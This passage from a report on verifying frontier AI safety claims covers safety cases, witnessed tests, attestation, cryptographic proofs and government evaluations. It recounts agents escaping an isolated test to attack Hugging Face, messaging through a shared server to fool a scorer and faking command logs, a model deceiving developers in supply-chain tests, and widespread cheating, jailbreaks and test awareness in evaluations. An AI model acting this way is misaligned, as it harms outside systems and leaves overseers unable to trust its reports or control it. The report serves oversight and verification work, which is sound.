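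This approach makes it harder for a developer to rely on a general assurance of safety, and lets readers see which claim failed. It also shows how the claims depend on one another. If Apollo found that the reasoning behind subversion would not be detectable, OpenAI's clean record of internal use would become much weaker evidence. But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News, so it may be unable to follow up a problem it discovers elsewhere.

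On 29 September, OpenAI proposed using safety cases itself. Developers would write one before each frontier reinforcement learning run, rather than waiting until the model was ready for release. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review it, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each could veto the run. The proposal also recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block the run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

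A hold point before training makes sense because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model, and the managers with a veto all work for the developer. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full compliance would be a large improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

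OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, but the paper does not mention an outside reviewer with the power to stop a model.

OpenAI's leaders later suggested that companies should prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard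 to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If only OpenAI can calculate when its model reaches a threshold, it also controls when it has to prove its safeguards adequate.

### Reviewing a design that nobody can read

A reviewer can't read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a drawing, or identify which weights would help an attacker. The reviewer therefore has to rely more on training records, tests and the developer's procedures, as nuclear companies do for items that nobody can inspect afterwards.

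Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how evaluators can test checkpoints for worrying tendencies that are hidden by the time training ends, and inspect the training data and rewards to find out where a tendency came from. The source matters because a single faulty dataset is easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks.

The third method is to review the developer's decisions during training. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning from a model and train it on examples of more acceptable reasoning in response. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds they may have taught the model to write reassuring text without changing what it would do. A reviewer who saw only the final version could easily miss this. With a log of what staff saw and how they responded, a reviewer could at least see how often they had retrained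 the model this way.

These reviews can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. But nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much, so a reviewer could have a complete log and still no criterion for rejecting it. Apollo thinks covert misbehaviour is likely easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. It intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them.

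Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, can partly address the problem of unreadable weights by building probes, which detect particular patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, and other models then examine the reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Researchers can also alter the internal activity directly, which is called steering. For example, they can try to make a model less likely to treat a situation as a test, then see whether it behaves worse. Apollo Research cites the use of steering in alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Either technique could help a reviewer check whether the model in the cyber case was holding back.

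A probe detects only the kinds of pattern that researchers built it to find, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence about anything else. In 2024 Apollo Research wrote that nobody had shown any interpretability technique to be robust enough to rest a safety case on. Developers have since used such techniques regularly, but alongside other evidence. When OpenAI replayed July's attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, and the replay doesn't show how much the probes contributed to the alert.

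Redwood Research argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. It notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. A reviewer can reject a safety case if a probe reveals deception, but a lack of findings from probes is not yet enough reason to accept one.

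## Witnessing the tests and checking the records

Once the developer and the reviewer have agreed on a plan, somebody has to check that the developer follows it. An FAA witness can watch a landing gear drop test in person, but an AI safety evaluation may run overnight on hundreds of machines, and someone in the room would see little beyond the run's progress. A witness to an AI test therefore does most of the work before and after the run, and relies heavily on records.

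In the hypothetical example of the 200 cyber tasks, a witness drawing on aircraft and nuclear practice could fix the configuration, check the test environment, set hold points, observe the elicitation, secure the logs, re-run a sample, and compare the released model with the record.

### Before the run

The witness starts with the configuration record, an exact list of the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and computing budget that the developer is about to test. The developer can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so an outsider can keep it without holding the developer's secrets. The witness should watch the calculation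 or supply the program, since the developer could otherwise hash the wrong file, by accident or on purpose.

Besides the hash of the weights, the record needs separate hashes for the classifier that screens requests, the system prompt and the software that runs the model as an agent. If the developer loosens the classifier, the weights and their hash stay the same, but attackers get more help. Microsoft's Azure cloud already does something similar for its confidential AI service. It publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

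A hash can also be stricter than the witness wants. If a developer stores the same weights at lower numerical precision to save money, the hash changes whether or not the model behaves differently, so somebody still has to find out whether the lower precision matters.

The witness should next check that the test environment is sealed, meaning that the model can reach only the machines and services that the plan lists. An engineer can test this by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, and by leaving a harmless file in one agent's workspace to see whether another agent can find it. A network diagram is poor evidence, because diagrams go out of date. The witness should also ask for evidence that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task may start looking for a way to cheat.

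The witness and the developer then agree on hold points, as in nuclear work. The first official run should wait for the configuration record and the environment check, because any correction to the set-up after the developer has seen a score will look like an attempt to improve the score. The release should wait for the final comparison. The third hold point is unscheduled. If an agent reaches anything outside the plan, all runs stop until somebody has explained how. The rest of the work can go ahead without the witness, as long as the logs are good.

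### During the run

Elicitation is probably the easiest part of a test to weaken without breaking the plan. If the plan promises three engineers for two weeks, they could turn up every day and achieve very little. The witness can look at which prompts and tools they tried, when they stopped, and whether the score was still rising then. The witness can also compare their work with what the company does when it wants a high score. If the software in its product launch completes 30% of similar tasks and the safety team's version completes 12%, the witness should ask why the safety team didn't use the better software. The witness still can't tell whether more skilled engineers would have got further.

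The logs have to include failed and discarded runs. The developer can give every run a number before it starts and send the log straight to storage that neither the test team nor the model can alter. If the reported runs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the witness asks about run 4. A run may be discarded for an innocent reason, such as a power cut, but the developer should write down the reason before anyone calculates the score.

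### Reporting one run out of five

The developer in the earlier example does five full runs of a model with a true success rate of 12% and reports only the lowest score. If the attempts are independent, each run of 200 tasks produces 24 successes on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 4.6 tasks (2.3 percentage points). The lowest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is 12 − (1.16 × 2.3), or about 9.3%.

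The limit is 10%, so reporting only the lowest run typically turns a fail into a pass, even though the reported score is accurate. The average of all five runs would be 10% or less only about 3% of the time. A team that keeps repairing its test software until the score looks reasonable can get the same result without meaning to.

Repeating the test once wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because a new run would usually score between 7.5% and 16.5%, and most scores in that range don't clearly contradict 9.3%. A complete list of runs would show it immediately.

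### Reading a sample of the transcripts

The score doesn't show how the model behaved. Five runs with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks produce 10,000 transcripts, far more than a witness can read, so the witness has to sample them.

If 1% of the transcripts show a problem, such as the model giving up after recognising a test, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each transcript in the sample has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

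If only one transcript in a thousand is bad, the same sample of 300 will miss the problem 74% of the time, and the witness would need to read about 3,000 to bring that back down to 5%. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad transcript. If 1% of transcripts are bad, a reader who overlooks half of the bad ones will miss the problem in a sample of 300 about 22% of the time. The witness also has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick 300 clean transcripts even if a third of the full set were bad.

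### After the run

The witness next re-runs some of the tasks in the recorded configuration to check that the logs describe what the system really does. The new transcripts usually won't match the old ones word for word. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's results can change with the low-level software, the number of requests the machine handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. One changed word can then change everything after it, so the witness has to compare success rates and general behaviour. If the logs record five successes on 50 tasks and the re-run produces 25, something is wrong.

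On release day, the witness compares the released weights, prompt, tools and safeguards with the record. The comparison applies only to that day, and a matching file on the developer's disk doesn't prove that the servers are using it. A company could send some customers to a cheaper model without telling them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that there was considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, and that doing so appeared feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

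### Hardware that signs the result

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory. It is designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key. Someone elsewhere can check the signature, a process called attestation.

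*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The evaluator loads encrypted questions and test code, and the developer loads encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. If customers later use the model on similar hardware, that hardware can check that they are getting the audited version and sign each answer. The method could therefore cover the final comparison as well as the test.

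Their prototype was slow because the hardware they chose couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, against 58.9% for a less compressed version on a GPU. They could prove which model took the test, but most customers would want the less compressed version.

Newer chips remove much of this difficulty. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU to attest to evaluations, further training and chat sessions, and reported less than 11% overhead for common operations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found an even smaller slowdown from the secure mode, although poorly configured software could lose 30 to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid, both at the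 company Confidential.ai, did not measure how much attestation itself slows the system or test whether the protection works.

Cost may soon matter less than who controls the building where the tests run. Trusted execution environments are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the machine, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so a verifier has to judge the location separately. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Schnabl and colleagues, however, argue that encrypted memory keeps physical attackers out, but users must still trust the hardware vendor. A frontier developer testing a model in its own data centre has physical access to the machine. The attestation would be more convincing if a government or an unrelated cloud company controlled the machine, but the developer would then have to let its encrypted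 weights leave its data centre.

A signed result also doesn't show how many other results the developer threw away. The public log helps if the hardware makes an entry before each run begins. If it makes one only at the end, a developer might stop an unwelcome run before it is logged.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like a hash. For each answer, the developer can then generate a proof that the committed model produced that text from a given prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights.

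On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens, or pieces of text, per second on one H100 GPU. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens.

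Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, handles longer texts and can verify a complete reply, including any random choices the model made while writing it. But unlike FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret, Sable reveals a little about the computation in each proof. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

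The four measurements in the table come from Schnabl and colleagues for secure processors, Asad and Grunseid for secure GPUs, Help Net Security and Infobae for FlashProve, and Solberg for Sable. The figures for the two proof systems use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processors | 8 billion | 21.7 times GPU inference | Requires trust in the hardware vendor; compressed model |
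| Secure GPUs | 229 billion | About 1.5% slower on four GPUs, 3% on eight | Requires trust in the chip makers and whoever controls the site |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | At most 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Tested up to 16,384 tokens; proofs leak closed weights over time |

Both proof systems work on a version of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers, and this version behaves differently from the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. Sable's version of one model matched the original's first choice of token 86.3% of the time. For the proof to be meaningful, the developer would have to test and sell the whole-number version.

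The length limits are probably a bigger obstacle than the computing time. An agent working on a hard cyber task can easily produce a million tokens, and FlashProve can't handle texts anywhere near that long. At FlashProve's speed, proving 200 such transcripts would take one GPU about three weeks, which a frontier developer could afford, though the time per token would rise with length. A proof also covers only what the model computed, so it would still pass if somebody tampered with a tool's output before the model read it.

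Spot checks require much less computation than a full proof. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a computation and then reveals a small selection for checking. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, to prove an inference in full on a model with 7 billion parameters. But spot checks can miss a change in an unchecked part of the computation.

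### The test environment that wasn't sealed

Proof of which model was running would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

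METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two weaknesses that a check before the test might have caught. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents shared an internal server for software packages that didn't keep users' activity separate, and they used it as a message board. The benchmark's creators also estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. A witness who asked which services the agents shared and whether every task had a solution would have had a good chance of finding both problems.

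There were also earlier warnings. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June, 11 days before the test runs began, a model gained administrator access to the package server. If someone at OpenAI had noticed this activity, and unauthorised access had triggered a hold point, the runs could not have started until somebody had investigated.

Besides Hugging Face, the incident involved a rented computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which the agents used after someone had hacked that customer. METR adds that agents from other companies have reportedly set up improvised message boards in separate incidents. A check before the test can find a connection that somebody left open, but it is less likely to find a flaw that nobody knows about, and cyber evaluations measure how well a model finds such flaws.

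### What the investigators could reconstruct

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

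OpenAI chose which records to supply, and this affected what the investigators could learn. It had originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators noted how incomplete this set was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for any agent that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

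To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A witness to an ordinary test could make the same check with any record that the test team doesn't control, for instance by picking entries from the bill for computing time and asking for the matching run for each.

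In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it appear that they had run one command when they had really run another. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out more subtle falsification. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but couldn't rule it out. This is a strong argument for storing logs where the model under test can't reach them.

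Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using free credits worth roughly $400,000. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Its analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent it described, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, later described its work as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

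GPT-5.6 Sol was also reading about an attack that other copies of it had taken part in. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, although the developer might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor. People could also read a random sample, but 300 transcripts of this length would have been far too much for three people to read in six days.

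The investigators couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR says a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI also limited the work to seven questions, which didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

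### How much formal witnessing takes place

Formal witnessing of a developer's own tests would mean signing off the configuration, following the official run and comparing the released model with the record. Such witnessing was barely documented by late 2026, and the better-known outside work was different. The team at OpenAI arrived after the attack and worked from the records that remained. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports assessed arguments and evidence, while the government institutes are known mainly for running their own tests. Developers may have allowed formal witnessing under confidentiality agreements, but the public can't rely on it if it was never disclosed.

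The closest published example is probably the review of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI trained to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. OpenAI gave outside reviewers records of the model's attempts, published which of their recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. It calls the result "methodological confirmation". The reviewers could judge whether the evidence they saw supported OpenAI's conclusion, but without a complete list of runs, they could not have known whether they had seen all of it.

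In the papers on secure hardware, "attested" refers to a chip's signature that an outsider can check. But when METR writes that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, it means only that OpenAI said they were. The investigators noticed no redactions, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't compare the transcripts with the originals.

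## Repeating the tests independently

A witness can confirm that a developer ran the agreed test, but not whether the result would be the same if somebody else set up the experiment. An outsider has to run its own tests to find that out. The government bodies best known for doing this are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

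### From the agreement to the published result

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such agreements with both governments, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After signing, a developer has to give the testers access to its model without losing control of the weights. It can do this by keeping the model on its own servers and giving the testers a private connection.

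According to METR (2026), its access for a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. As in the invented case, testers need versions with and without safeguards to tell whether a low score means the model lacks skill or a classifier blocked the attack.

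The testers then run their own tasks. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine many steps into one attack. Testers have good reason to keep at least some tasks private, since public ones may have been in the model's training data.

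Next, specialists attack the safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But AISI could still bypass every system it tested, so a longer time means that an attack takes more work but doesn't show that the model is safe.

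The testers report what they find so that the developer can fix it. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The centre's staff first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, but they then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

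After the developer makes repairs, the testers should attack the new version. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's own testers had confirmed that this configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. The fix may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

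AISI says it reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the score. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

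### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

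The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range has three separate groups of Windows systems, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic, and nobody planted a route through it. The model has to recover the research network administrator's scrambled password.

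On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

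These results also have limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the range had no security team to respond to an attack, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. AISI plans to correct this in the next version. The error makes the result weaker evidence that the models can carry out a complete break-in, but it doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same range.

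Both ranges measure whether a model can carry out an attack when asked. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI also tested whether it would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. With its cyber classifiers off, the model completed an attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

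The original instructions may have been unclear. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, which is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding.

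By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often overall and still be more likely to attempt one particular kind of attack, which the total alone would not show.

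### What ten attempts can establish

AISI saw three successes in ten attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 30% with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten less than 3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with AISI's result.

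The table gives the same calculation for AISI's other results on the ranges. The counts come from AISI and, for Zero Energy, from Mathur.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
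| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The rise from three successes to six could be due to chance, because two versions with an identical 45% success rate would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Results on Cooling Tower, a range simulating industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement, because the first version couldn't complete it. AISI concluded that testing a later checkpoint of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, so a test of an early version can go out of date before the model is on sale.

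A small sample can still prove that a model is able to complete an attack, since one success is enough if the model didn't cheat. The exact success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Small samples are much worse at confirming that a model stays below a limit, which is what developers often want to claim.

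In the invented case, the developer claims that its model completes at most 10% of hard cyber tasks. Suppose a government institute tries 50 similar tasks and the model completes four, or 8%. This result would not confirm the claim, because the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%, so the true rate could be well above the limit. If the model kept completing 8% of the tasks, the institute would need to run roughly 900 of them before the whole interval fell below 10%.

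Running the same 50 tasks many times would give a more precise score on those tasks, but wouldn't show whether they were typical. Similarly, the intervals for the ranges allow for luck over ten or so attempts on one simulated network, but not for the difference between that network and a real company's.

### Weak effort, suspicious models and cheating

Even with enough tasks, an honest repeat can give a misleadingly low score. One reason is lack of time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. SecureBio had four days for its own Astra tests, which is enough for only two runs of that length one after the other. An evaluator with four days could run many copies at once, but if a faulty set-up made them all fail, it would have little time to fix it and start again.

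Limits on computing have a similar effect. AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at that limit. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the scores and how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. An independent low score is convincing only if the outside tester tried at least as hard as the developer to get a high one. In the invented case, the institute's 8% would be weak evidence about the developer's claim if the institute had used a smaller budget or worse agent software.

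The model may also detect that it is being tested, which AISI calls the main limitation of its supply-chain results. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved better because it inferred that somebody was watching, or worse because it inferred that nobody could get hurt. Making the test environment less recognisable is difficult. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside an isolated environment identified the organisation testing it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

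Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also told readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

Cheating usually raises the score, because the model gets credit for tasks it hasn't solved. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target and probed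 the test software for answers.

AISI found these attempts by having another model read the transcripts. AISI checked that model against examples that people had identified, but the model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the tested models didn't work well, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. A grader who looked only at the final answer would be even less likely to notice the cheating.

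METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly cheating can damage a measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

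METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). The upper end of that interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

Counting every case of cheating as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting every case as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Discarding the cases left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

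METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own results because METR's independent test had not produced a firm figure.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

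### The American centre

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). According to the Department of Commerce, the president ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

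The centre's formal job has stayed the same through its changes of name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. (The classified cyber benchmark is separate.) The centre also assesses foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour.

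The centre does this on $10 million a year, the same amount for three years running. Estimates vary, but the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

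The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still running the centre as acting director.

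Outsiders can see less of the centre's work than before. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre and AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the centre found, though the centre may have found some that nobody disclosed.

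In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

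Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass American companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says in América TeVé that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and distracts from privacy and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain these decisions to the public.

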